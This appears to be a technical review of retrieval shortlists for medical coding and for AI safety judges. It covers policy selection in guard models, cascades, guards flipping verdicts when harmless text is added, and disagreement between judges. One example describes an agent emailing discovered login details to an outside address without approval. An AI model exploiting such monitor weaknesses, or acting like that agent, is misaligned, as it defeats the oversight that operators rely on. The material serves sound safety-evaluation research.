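However, the test diagnoses read like official code titles. One was "Burn of unspecified degree of trunk, unspecified site, sequela", which few doctors would write. Kwan built the search index from the official code files, so the search had to match nearly identical phrases. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 was much better at recognizing a code on a list than at recalling one, but it provides little evidence about ordinary clinical language.

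*Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 language models on more realistic phrases. These were 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a search engine for a primary-care classification with about 1,300 codes. The search index held 73,563 terms, including acronyms and everyday phrases. Each model was given the search results for each expression and asked for one code or an empty answer.

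The best model, GPT-4.5, reached an F1 of 0.874. Taking the first search result gave 0.804, so the search alone accounted for most of that score. GPT-4o scored 0.427 without the search results and about 0.3 higher with them.

Newer models depend less on a list. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,511 short Russian diagnoses to three-character ICD categories. Their trained classifier ranked the right category in its top ten for 93.05% of them.

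| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier's first choice | 74.32% |
| Qwen3.5-122B chooses from the ten | 80.41% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, no shortlist | 81.01% |
| Classifier, ranking model and selective use of Qwen3.5-122B | 83.19% |

When the correct category was on the list of ten candidates, Qwen3.5-122B picked it 86% of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol did slightly better overall without a shortlist, but this comparison doesn't isolate the shortlist's effect because the models differ. Kopanichuk and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6-Sol with the ten candidates.

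The best system used the language model, Qwen3.5-122B, for only the 32% of diagnoses where a learned rule predicted it would help. Even without the extra ranking model, selective use reached 82.13%, more than using the language model every time, so the language model must have replaced some correct first choices with wrong ones.

### Why whole notes are harder

A short diagnosis usually has one correct code, and its wording often resembles the code's description. A discharge summary is far longer and usually needs many codes. A single vector for a summary that mentions a broken wrist, diabetes and a history of smoking would blend all three, and might not be close to the vector for any of their codes.

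Systems for whole notes therefore extract phrases first and search for each one separately. When they overlook a phrase, they miss its code, and tests on ready-made diagnoses don't measure these misses. Some codes also have no matching phrase in the note to search for, which probably contributed to CodeSeeker's near-zero score on injuries and their causes.

*KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.35 for Kwan's method on two sets of clinical notes, far below the method's perfect score on single diagnoses.

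*Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant* (Puts, Zegers and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a similar pipeline lost at each step, using 1,000 Spanish clinical cases in which people had marked the evidence for every code. A trained model finds a key term, such as "cirrhosis", and GPT-4 expands it to the full phrase that supports the code. GPT-4 then writes an ICD-style description, the search returns the 50 closest codes, and GPT-4 picks one. Each score below assumes that the later steps make no mistakes.

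| Last step included | F1 |
|---|---|
| Finding the key term | 0.824 |
| Expanding it to the full phrase | 0.509 |
| Retrieving 50 codes | 0.378 |
| Choosing a code | 0.305 |

The largest loss occurred before the search began. The metric is strict because it also requires the system to locate the evidence in the text, but an earlier trained system scored 0.633 on the same task.

Retrieval was also weak. In a sample of 25 cases, the right code was missing from the 50 candidates for 37.1% of diagnoses and 71.7% of procedures. Searching with the original phrase instead of GPT-4's description raised these rates to 42.1% and 76.4%.

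Many of the procedure codes in the dataset are shortened versions with no official description, so the search had nothing to match. When Puts and colleagues accepted any longer code that contained the shortened one, the failure rate fell to 23.6% for procedures but barely changed for diagnoses. Some official descriptions are too vague to match what doctors write. "Lower limb weakness", for instance, may have to go under a category like "Other malaise".

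Chen and colleagues' system, KREL, does better with the full list of more than 70,000 codes. GPT-4o first rewrites each relevant finding as a search query, such as "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b" for "CKD stage 3b". A search then collects candidate codes, a second model ranks them and removes most, and GPT-4o checks the rest against the note and the coding rules.

| Stage | Codes per note | Recall | Precision |
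|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 467 | 0.734 | 0.01 |
| Ranking | 49 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o's final check | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Of every 100 correct codes, the search missed about 27, the ranking step removed another 11 and GPT-4o rejected 9. The two shortlisting steps, search and ranking, therefore caused about four-fifths of the losses, although GPT-4o's check was essential for precision. Extracting good phrases mattered even more, since final recall fell from 0.53 to 0.19 when Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's queries with terms from a standard medical text tool.

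KREL also uses the ICD tree in its search. It starts from the 200 entries closest to the query, at any level, and follows many promising branches down to the leaves, so it doesn't have to choose one branch early. This kept 73.4% of the correct codes, compared with 70.6% for a flat search that returned slightly more candidates. Using the tree also raised the final F1 slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51.

A much longer shortlist can keep nearly every correct code. In *Multi-stage Retrieve and Re-rank Model for Automatic Medical Coding Recommendation*, Wang, Mercer and Rudzicz (2024) reduced MIMIC-III's 8,922 codes to an average of 1,460 per note and still kept 99.22% of the correct ones. A word-matching step then cut the list to 1,299, and a trained model ranked the rest. The model reached a micro-F1 of 0.603 and a macro-F1 of 0.114, compared with 0.579 and 0.097 when it ranked all the codes. Since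 the first shortlist left out so few correct codes, ranking probably caused most of the remaining errors.

This method is hard to copy elsewhere because the first shortlist came from the patient's billing codes and prescriptions rather than the note. One kind of billing code groups patients partly by diagnosis, so it may already contain part of the answer. A list of 1,299 codes with descriptions would also make a very long prompt for a language model.

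### When the right label is missing

If the search drops the only correct label, the judge has only wrong labels to choose from, and picking one adds a false alarm to the miss. Some pipelines require the judge to pick one. In *H-DDx*, a 2025 framework for scoring diagnoses, the prompt has GPT-4o choose exactly one of 15 retrieved disease names.

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tests what models do when the correct label is missing. One task used 1,000 bank-customer questions from Banking77. With all 77 labels present, GPT-4o was right 69.4% of the time. When the option "none-of-them" replaced the correct label, GPT-4o chose it for only 1.8% of the questions. That rose to 6.2% when the instructions mentioned the answer instead of the label list including it.

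Banking77 has many overlapping labels, so a label similar to the missing one may sometimes have been a reasonable answer. The right answer is clearer in simple questions about children's stories. When it was missing there, GPT-4o detected this about 80% of the time with either kind of hint, while people did so at least 96% of the time.

Newer models still make this mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid and said that wrong choices would lose a point. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%. Lack of knowledge explains little of this, because the rates were almost as high on questions the models had consistently answered correctly before.

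The wording of the instruction made a large difference. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time on questions it had previously solved. The rate fell to 9.1% when the prompt also said that there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect.

Mathematics may be a favourable case, since a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed. A model can't check a category of harm this way, and a shortlist contains the labels that most resemble the text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), a study of Jev and other decision models, shows how much this resemblance matters. When every option was wrong, the models selected "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists of randomly chosen options, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Low confidence didn't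 reveal the errors either, since the models' average confidence without a "none" option was between 0.74 and 0.87 on the court cases and on a test of choosing software tools.

Giving a model the option not to choose a label can also make it miss answers it would otherwise get right. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding the option "Unknown" lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on one logic test from 78.4% to 53.0%. On two tests of general and scientific knowledge, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. An operator should therefore test a "none" option both on lists that contain the right label and on lists that don't.

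When a harm judge answers "none of these", the text could be safe or could break a rule missing from the shortlist. The prompt should offer these as separate answers, so that the software can run a second search for texts with an unlisted violation or check them against the full taxonomy. The prompt for a judge that gives a yes or no for each label should also include a separate answer for unlisted violations, because otherwise a text that gets a no for every label would count as safe.

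### Choosing the length of the shortlist

A larger k makes it less likely that the search drops the right label, but it also gives the judge more wrong labels to choose from. When each text has one correct label, the trade is simple:

accuracy = r(k) × a(k)

Overall accuracy with a shortlist of k labels is r(k) × a(k), where r(k) is shortlist recall and a(k) is the judge's accuracy when the right label is on the list. In the Russian test with ten candidates, overall accuracy was 0.9305 × 0.864 = 0.804. If a longer list raised recall to 97%, overall accuracy would improve as long as a(k) stayed above 83%.

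An operator can measure r(k) without running the judge by running the search on labelled texts and recording the rank of every correct label. These ranks give r for any k. The operator needs to calculate r separately for rare labels.

A longer list helps only if the missing labels rank just below the cutoff. In the primary-care test, going from 10 results to 200 only reduced the share of expressions with no correct code on the list from 16% to 13%. Some of those expressions were too vague to have a correct code. For others, better descriptions or synonyms would probably help more than a longer list.

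To measure a(k), the operator should use the same texts at every list length and always include the correct label. The other labels should be the closest incorrect ones from the search, in shuffled order, because random labels would be too easy to reject. Testing only the texts whose correct label the search returned would mix the effect of list length with that of text difficulty, since longer lists also bring in texts that are harder to match.

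The primary-care test has that weakness, but it suggests that strong models perform almost as well with long lists as with short ones. For expressions with a correct code among the results, o3 had an F1 of 0.892 with 10 results and 0.887 with 100. The F1 of the smaller Gemma 3 27B fell from 0.876 to 0.835. Longer lists contained more entries with a correct code, so the test may understate the harm from distractors.

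A fixed k can also be too small for multi-label texts. A shortlist of five can't hold all the correct labels for a conversation that breaks six rules. Wang and colleagues instead kept every code that passed a threshold, so the shortlist's length can vary from text to text.

A comparison of shortlisting methods should include the full list of labels whenever it fits in the prompt, because the full list has 100% recall. Suppose a judge given all 14 of Llama Guard 4's categories picks the right one 90% of the time. A shortlist of ten removes only four options, and if it keeps the right category for 97% of texts, the judge would have to be right on about 93% of those texts to match the full list's accuracy.

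## Selecting the relevant safety policy before judging

Some operators have a set of policies rather than a list of labels. A company that runs AI agents might have one policy for sending messages outside the company, another for deleting files and a third for making payments, each with a dozen clauses. A guard that first selects the policies that seem relevant and reads only those has a much shorter prompt, but it may select the wrong ones.

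*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest direct test of shortlisting in AI safety. Its guard model, also called RePolicy, judges a trajectory, the full record of an agent's work on a task. The guard first receives only the title and scope of each policy. It can retrieve the full text of up to five policies in one request, and then generates its reasoning and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The released library has 30 policies with 358 clauses.

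In one example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a database. The agent finds the login details in a file and emails them to an outside address without asking the user. RePolicy selects the policy on external messaging, which requires the user to approve both the message and the recipient, and returns "unsafe".

### Decoys and rewards

To train RePolicy, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write more than 20,000 safe and unsafe trajectories. They grouped the trajectories by the operation the agent performs, wrote a policy for each group and paired every trajectory with one policy. Organizing policies by operation probably makes selection easier, because a guard can identify an operation, such as sending an email, before judging whether it did any harm.

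Each training example has its own list of 15 to 35 policies. One is correct, and the others either cover unrelated operations or are decoys, which are invented policies the guard should ignore. A list has 9.2 decoys on average. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the policies and change their identifiers from one example to the next, as Feng and colleagues did with rules.

RePolicy is built on a model with 4 billion parameters. It learned first from 5,000 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which it makes 16 attempts at each example and training favours the attempts with the highest reward:

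reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × policy + 0.6 × verdict

Each term is either 1 or 0. The policy term is 1 if the model calls the correct policy, and extra calls are not penalized. During this stage, the average number of policies called grew from about 1.9 to 3.2, while the share of trajectories that included the correct policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5%. Calling three of the 30 policies at random would include the correct one only 10% of the time, so the model learned to select relevant policies. Because it could call several policies, its first choice would be right less than 98.5% of the time. The model called decoys less than 1% of the time.

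### Why detection improved as selection got harder

Jiang and colleagues then varied the number of candidate policies. F1 on the unsafe class, averaged over six sets of agent trajectories, rose from 86.1 with 10 policies to 88.1 with 40, then slipped to 87.9 with 50. The rate of correct policy selection fell from about 99.4% with 10 policies to 97.1% with 50.

A longer list gives the guard more chances to miss the right policy, but it also covers more situations. The six test sets come from other researchers and have no reference policies, so the selection figures presumably come from Jiang and colleagues' own data, where the right policy is always on the list. A list of ten may contain no policy that applies to a trajectory from one of the test sets.

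The loss from harder selection is also small. Even if every overlooked policy led to a wrong verdict, a 2.3-point drop in selection would lower accuracy by at most 2.3 points. The real loss is probably smaller, because a model can often recognize a leaked password without the policy.

The results on individual test sets fit this explanation. Cutting the list from 30 policies to ten lowered F1 by about 4.6 points on AgentHazard and 3.2 on OpenAgentSafety, but by at most about one point on the other four. The longer list, like the extra categories in Aegis 2.0, probably helped by covering more harms. The released library has only 30 policies, so the lists of 40 and 50 must have included others. If those were decoys, they could not have improved coverage, which would explain why the score levelled off.

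Fifty policies is a small library. With thousands, the scope descriptions alone would make a long prompt, and the guard would need a search step before choosing a policy. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the library always contains an applicable policy, so they did not test what happens when none applies.

### How much selection contributes

With 30 policies, RePolicy's overall F1 was 88.15, compared with 84.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 19 other systems. This lead is weak evidence about selection, because the general models received no policies. The ablation is more informative, as removing policy selection from training lowered the overall score to 85.83. It is unclear whether the ablated model read the whole policy library or no policies, and only the first would be a fair test of shortlisting.

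About three-quarters of the difference comes from AgentHazard and OpenAgentSafety. All 2,653 trajectories in AgentHazard are unsafe, so a guard can't lose points there for false alarms. Without AgentHazard, the gain from selection shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.6. F1 on the unsafe class generally penalizes false alarms only lightly. A guard that called every trajectory unsafe would average 79.8 across the six test sets, higher than 16 of the 19 other systems. It would score 79.1 on OpenAgentSafety, where RePolicy scores 62.8.

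On a separate validation set, selection did reduce false alarms. RePolicy wrongly flagged 3.0% of trajectories, compared with 5.0% for the version without selection, and missed harm in 6.8%, compared with 7.2%.

RePolicy failed to call the right policy for only 1.4% of the validation trajectories but gave the wrong verdict on 9.8%. At least six of every seven errors therefore occurred after it had called the right policy, so better selection could do little to prevent them.

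### When reading every policy worked better

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) directly compared selected policies with the full list. Its guard is a small classifier that picks one of 73 leaf policies from a tree and judges the agent's action under it. Selection is easier than in RePolicy because the caller states the kind of audit and, where relevant, which law or company policy applies. The guard picked the right leaf 93.1% of the time using the tree and 92.4% using a flat list, a difference within the margin of error.

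The table shows accuracy on 86 cases with a safe/unsafe label. The times are averages over a slightly larger set of 128 cases.

| Policies the guard read | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen through the tree | 66.3% | 205 ms |
| One, chosen from a flat list | 68.6% | 152 ms |
| The correct one, supplied by the researchers | 67.4% | 74 ms |
| All 73 | 79.1% | 725 ms |

Even perfect selection did not help, so the guard's errors came mostly from the judging step. In 41 cases about compliance with laws and company policies, the guard always selected the right leaf but gave the right verdict only 18 times. When given all 73 policies instead, it gave the right verdict 33 times.

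The guard flagged more cases when given the full list of policies than when given one policy chosen through the tree. With the full list, it classified 11 of 50 unsafe cases as safe, compared with 27 with the single policy. It also flagged seven of 36 safe cases, compared with one. The other policies may have contained rules that the selected one lacked, or the amount of text about harm may have made ordinary actions look suspicious. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the gap in accuracy runs from 0 to about 26 points.

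The guard was worse at naming the violation when it read the full list. It returned categories from outside the correct policy's taxonomy in 115 of 128 cases, compared with 12 through the tree. Selection might therefore suit an operator who needs the category, while the full list might suit one who needs only a safe/unsafe verdict.

RePolicy and Jev-Guard may have produced different results because each guard uses its selection differently. RePolicy can combine several policies and writes out its reasoning, whereas Jev-Guard reads a single leaf and answers directly.

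### Actions that fall under several policies

RePolicy's selection score can't show whether the system missed a second applicable policy, because each training trajectory has only one reference policy. Nguy (2026), in *Which Rules Matter Now?*, gives the example of an employee who wants to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to an outside AI vendor. The company's rules on procurement, privacy, information security and AI governance could all apply. A lenient score would count finding any one of them as a success, even if the system missed the other three.

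Nguy proposes averaging the vectors of each policy's text and selecting every policy whose average is close enough to the proposed action. If none is close enough, the system should use a fallback instead of treating the action as permitted. Averaging could hide a rare but important clause, such as a rule on deleting temporary copies. Nguy has not yet tested the proposal.

A stricter score counts a search as successful only if it returns every clause needed. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) reports that, on one set of regulatory questions, the search system LightRAG found 45.3% of the needed clauses in its top ten results, but found every needed clause for only 32.5% of questions.

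A rule can resemble a text without applying to it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a method that retrieves rules by whether they apply. The most useful preparation step was rewriting each rule as a concrete condition and action. Without it, scores fell by 4.6 points on Wikipedia's neutrality rules and 6.7 points on basketball-league rules.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) compares search methods for checking confidentiality agreements against a company's policy. The methods select paragraphs of the agreement, not clauses of the policy. A language model usually picked more useful paragraphs than an embedding search did, but neither method did materially better than giving the judge the whole agreement.

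Retrieval may be most useful when a rule contains a convention the judge could not guess. In an example from *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), a model labels the question "Are drugs necessarily a negative thing?" harmless. The operator's policy treats rhetorical questions that defend a prohibited subject as a risk, and retrieval gives the model that rule.

### Cascades select texts instead of policies

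In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute selects which texts go to a judge that uses more. This reduces the number of texts the judge processes, whereas a shortlist reduces the number of rules it checks each text against. An operator can use both.

The small classifiers that screen content for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner also help select the relevant policy, since they look for content in a particular domain, such as biology or self-harm. Even with this screening, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computation in some launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade that adds only about 1% to computation. Its first stage is a probe, a classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activations and needs very little computation. The probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones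 to a stronger classifier.

If the first stage costs c₁ per text, the second costs c₂ and a share p of texts reaches the second, a cascade is cheaper than using the second stage alone when

c₁ + p × c₂ < c₂, or p < 1 − c₁/c₂

If the first stage of a cascade costs a tenth as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as it passes fewer than 90% of texts to the second stage. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model with a fast and a slow mode, uses this rule and also reports the cascade's effect on accuracy. The cascade did better than either mode alone at detecting phishing. It scored 2.0 points below the better mode at reviewing agents' risks and 14.2 points below it at detecting refusals, where the fast mode alone was nearly perfect.

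In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a model with 147 million parameters passed uncertain prompts to a second-stage guard with 8 billion. F1 rose from 77.4 to 81.1 when the share of prompts passed on increased from 43% to 62%.

A cascade limits recall, as a shortlist does, but its misses can be worse because a harmful text that the first stage clears gets through entirely.

### Guards that accept any policy

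Guards that accept any policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard, leave the operator to select the policy. Selecting the right one helps only if the guard follows it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this with texts that violated a policy, removing only the violated rules from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" for only 36% of the texts. The general model Qwen3-4B did so for 64%, or 82% with reasoning turned on.

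If the search leaves the violated rule off the shortlist, a guard that does not apply its policy may still answer "unsafe", hiding the search's failure. Such a guard would also flag content that the operator has deliberately allowed. The order of the rules matters too, since shuffling them lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

Training can make a guard follow its policy more closely. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on the same content under different policies: the full set of rules, a subset, a single relevant rule or a single irrelevant one. The correct verdict was recalculated for each policy. On a test with changing rules, the guard was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a general model of similar design.

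### Irrelevant text can change a verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how five guards' verdicts change when five harmless passages retrieved from Wikipedia are added to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as a chatbot with a search tool might do. On average, a guard's verdict changed on 10.9% of requests, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong. Llama Guard 4's verdict changed on 24%.

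Adding one passage caused most of the changes, and adding up to ten caused few more. When the guards judged chatbots' replies, the average rate of change was 8.4%, and four of the five guards were slightly more stable with random passages than with relevant ones. When judging requests, however, Llama Guard 4 was less stable with random passages.

The passages made "safe" verdicts more likely. For harmless requests, most changes corrected a false alarm. The researchers suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content. Telling the guards to ignore the passages usually reduced the number of changed verdicts, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the changes to request verdicts were for the worse. In the one model with usable results, more reasoning reduced the rate of changed verdicts by only 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 for replies.

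Extra text can weaken safety, but in *Lost in the Noise*, unrelated text made chatbots better at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training without making them refuse more harmless questions.

The Wikipedia passages were part of the text being judged, so the results may not carry over to irrelevant policies in a guard's instructions. Policies describe harm, so they might push verdicts the other way, as the full list seems to have done in Jev-Guard. An operator could check this by adding unrelated policies to the prompt and counting how many verdicts change in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless texts.

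## How category boundaries affect agreement between judges

An operator may run two judges on the same texts as a check, or replace one judge with a newer model and expect the same verdicts. With a fine-grained taxonomy, the judges can often disagree about the category even if they flag the same texts, because they draw the boundaries between harms in different places.

### Splitting one harm into two

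Suppose two judges label the same 100 texts, and each labels 80 as safe, 10 as hate and 10 as harassment. They agree on which 20 texts are unsafe but choose different harms for 10 of them.

| | Judge B: safe | Judge B: hate | Judge B: harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: safe | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge A: hate | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge A: harassment | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The observed agreement is 0.90, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so

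kappa = (0.90 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.71

If the operator merges hate and harassment into one label, the judges agree on all 100 texts and kappa rises to 1.0, although neither judge has become better at spotting harm.

The kappa of 0.71 also overstates how well the judges name the harm. They agree on 10 of the 20 unsafe texts, the number expected by chance, so kappa on those texts alone is zero. All their agreement beyond chance comes from separating safe texts from unsafe ones. An operator can find out whether judges can tell two harms apart by calculating kappa only on the texts that both judges flagged.

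Merging categories can also lower kappa. An operator who enforces only the rule on harassment in effect merges hate with safe. The judges then agree on 5 harassing texts and 85 others, and kappa falls to 0.44. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that this happens in almost any table with three or more categories: merging some pair raises kappa, and merging some other pair lowers it. A merger of categories i and j raises kappa when

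(share of texts split between i and j) / (share expected by chance) > (1 − observed) / (1 − expected)

For hate and harassment, the left side is 0.10/0.02 = 5 and the right side is 0.10/0.34 = 0.29, so merging them helps. For safe and hate, the left side is zero.

A designer can therefore keep raising kappa by merging categories until only two remain. In one of Warrens's examples, a table of British fathers' and sons' occupations, successive mergers raised kappa from 0.18 with five classes to 0.41 with two. A different series of mergers lowered it to −0.28. Warrens cautions against choosing mergers on statistical grounds alone, since the resulting categories may be more reliable but make less sense.

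### When one label dominates

Finer categories also apply to fewer texts, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each of two judges assigns the label "arson" to two of 100 texts, but never to the same text. They still agree on 96 texts. The agreement expected by chance is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, so kappa is about −0.02.

Kappa is unstable with so few cases. If the judges had agreed on one arson text, kappa would have been 0.49. An operator needs many examples of a rare category before its kappa is reliable, and an overall figure can hide the problem. Warrens (2014) recommends reporting agreement separately for each category when there are three or more.

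Ordinary kappa also assumes that every text has exactly one label. If one judge labels the letter to the neighbours S2 and another labels it S2 and S10, kappa computed on their full sets of labels counts this as total disagreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) proposes a version of kappa that allows several labels per text and hierarchical categories.

### Agreement by type of harm

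In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues compared six judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3-27B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3-70B. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

The replies answered two groups of requests. The "operational misuse" group had 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The other group had 56 requests about violence and extremism, self-harm, crime and political uses. The table shows the range of Krippendorff's alpha across languages, with raw agreement in brackets. Alpha is a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters.

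| Question about the reply | Operational misuse | Violence group |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 to −0.01 (74–79%) | 0.42 to 0.61 (90–92%) |
| Is it a refusal? | 0.05 to 0.60 (99–100%) | 0.89 to 0.93 (95–97%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 to 0.19 (81–84%) | 0.46 to 0.65 (78–85%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.10 to 0.25 (85–94%) | −0.04 to 0.03 (54–61%) |

The judges agreed no more than chance would predict on whether replies about operational misuse were safe, although their raw agreement was at least 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly labeled them safe. The judges disagreed about policy, and a written rule on whether a language model may give such advice might have settled much of the disagreement.

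The gap between the two groups may partly reflect the replies, since most of those in the violence group were refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognize as safe. The published results for French and Farsi on operational misuse are identical in every column, which may be a copying error. The judges never had to choose a category of harm, so the study compares topics rather than taxonomies.

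A judge can be consistent just by always giving the same answer. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict on every operational-misuse reply in every language, so its alpha is undefined. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw consistency across languages, 80%, but the highest alpha, 0.58, because it gave different verdicts to different replies.

Judges also differ in which harms they flag most readily. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), two pairs of automated safety judges had kappas of only 0.47 and 0.48. The guard model ShieldGemma flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks and financial crime, but more replies about chemical and radiological weapons. WildGuard was more sensitive to hate speech and sexual harassment. Replacing one guard with the other could therefore change which harms go unflagged, even if the total number of flags stayed the same.

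In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found smaller differences in agreement when they compared one judge with people. GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators labeled chatbot replies in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. On a sample of 3,000 replies, kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, depending on the kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Kappa |
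|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.71 |
| Health misinformation | 0.70 |
| Harmless control | 0.68 |
| Religious hate or provocation | 0.67 |
| Offensive or hate speech | 0.66 |
| Political manipulation | 0.61 |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 0.61 |
| Misinformation or conspiracy | 0.59 |
| Tricky or ambiguous | 0.56 |

Overall agreement among the annotators was 0.67. Without that figure for each kind of prompt, it is unclear whether GPT-4o had trouble with misinformation or whether people disagree about it too. Many of the disagreements about misinformation were between neighbouring labels, such as "ambiguous" and "unsafe". When these received partial credit, kappa for misinformation rose from 0.59 to as much as 0.71, while kappa for harmful instructions hardly changed.

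### Overlap and precedence

Category boundaries can make judges disagree, as can unstated annotation conventions and the order of the labels. The simplest boundary problem is overlap, where two definitions fit the same text.

In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to build a safety benchmark, including its taxonomy of 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. When they asked language models to invent the categories, the proposals changed from run to run and left gaps, so they had an agent combine the taxonomies of three existing benchmarks instead. They acknowledge that the resulting categories overlap. For example, defamation appears under Human Rights, where it concerns individuals, and under Malicious Use, where it typically concerns organizations.

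A false story that a company's founder and board embezzled its pension fund would fit both Human Rights and Malicious Use. If two judges chose different ones, they would disagree at every level of the taxonomy. Replacing each category with its parent would not help, because that removes only disagreements between categories that share a parent. Zhu and colleagues score chatbots with a binary guard, so their results don't show how often this overlap matters.

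A catch-all category can overlap with all the others. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) matches passages from platforms' terms and conditions to the categories of the European Union's Digital Services Act. The classifier's precision was 0.75 for "Negative effects on civic discourse" and 0.67 for "Unsafe products", but only 0.12 for "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". That last category accounted for 23 of the 65 false positives. Because only one person labeled the passages, its low precision could reflect a vague category, a poor classifier or unreliable labels.

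Where definitions overlap, a precedence rule can tell judges which label to choose. Such a rule would have helped in *IndicSafe*, whose instructions define "safe" to include an appropriate refusal but also offer "refusal" as a separate label. A reply that politely declines to explain shoplifting therefore fits both. In *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican videos, the final label is hate speech when one annotator chooses hate speech and the other chooses offensive content. The researchers chose this rule partly to keep enough examples in each class. Because it applies only after the annotators have chosen their labels, it cannot help them agree.

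A precedence rule also discards information. If threats outranked insults, every judge might file the letter to the neighbours under S2, but the letter would then be missing from the operator's count of hateful texts. An operator who needs both facts should ask judges for every label that applies and use software to apply the precedence rule afterwards.

People can learn fine boundaries with practice. *Latent Hatred* (2021) reports that its categories of implicit hate were too subtle for crowd workers. Three research assistants trained on seven pilot batches and then reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.61, though a second check halfway through gave 0.55. *HarmThoughts* (2026) describes a taxonomy for sentences in a model's reasoning, with labels as similar as "Intent Assessment" and "Intent Rationalization". Two groups of annotators reached kappas of 0.74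 and 0.80, then reviewed their disagreements together and wrote rules for telling similar labels apart. However, the researchers had hired only people who passed a test on the taxonomy, which probably raised these scores.

### Severity and contested values

Some categories differ only in degree, so judges need to know where one ends and the next begins. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalyses HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 950 of the 1,924 posts in the test set. On 405 of those, every annotator chose either hate speech or offensive. Merging these two labels would reduce the share of disputed posts from 49% to 28%.

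Merging categories doesn't resolve disagreements about the boundaries that remain. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale of harm, and most disagreements were between adjacent levels. After the researchers merged the four levels into safe and harmful, kappa was still only 0.55. They had chosen borderline prompts, so agreement on ordinary prompts would probably be higher.

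Removing a middle category can also split judges between the categories on either side of it. *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020) reports that experts resolved 4,478 disputed labels and, in 347 cases, chose a category that neither annotator had picked. Most often in these cases, one annotator had chosen "Hostility" and the other "None", and the expert chose "Criticism".

More detailed rules can reduce ambiguity without changing the number of categories. O'Herlihy and Català (*Escaping the Agreement Trap*, 2026) used a language model to audit 37,286 moderation decisions from one Reddit community. The model received three versions of the same rules and reported whether the rules could also support the opposite decision.

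| Version of the rules | Decisions the model found ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% |
| With short descriptions and examples | 8.8% |
| Full text, with exceptions and edge cases | 7.4% |

Short descriptions brought most of the improvement. For decisions to remove a post, ambiguity fell from 32.0% to 10.2% with the descriptions and did not fall further with the full text. These figures come from one model's assessment of the rules and don't measure agreement between judges, but they suggest that a designer should try describing each category in a sentence or two before merging any.

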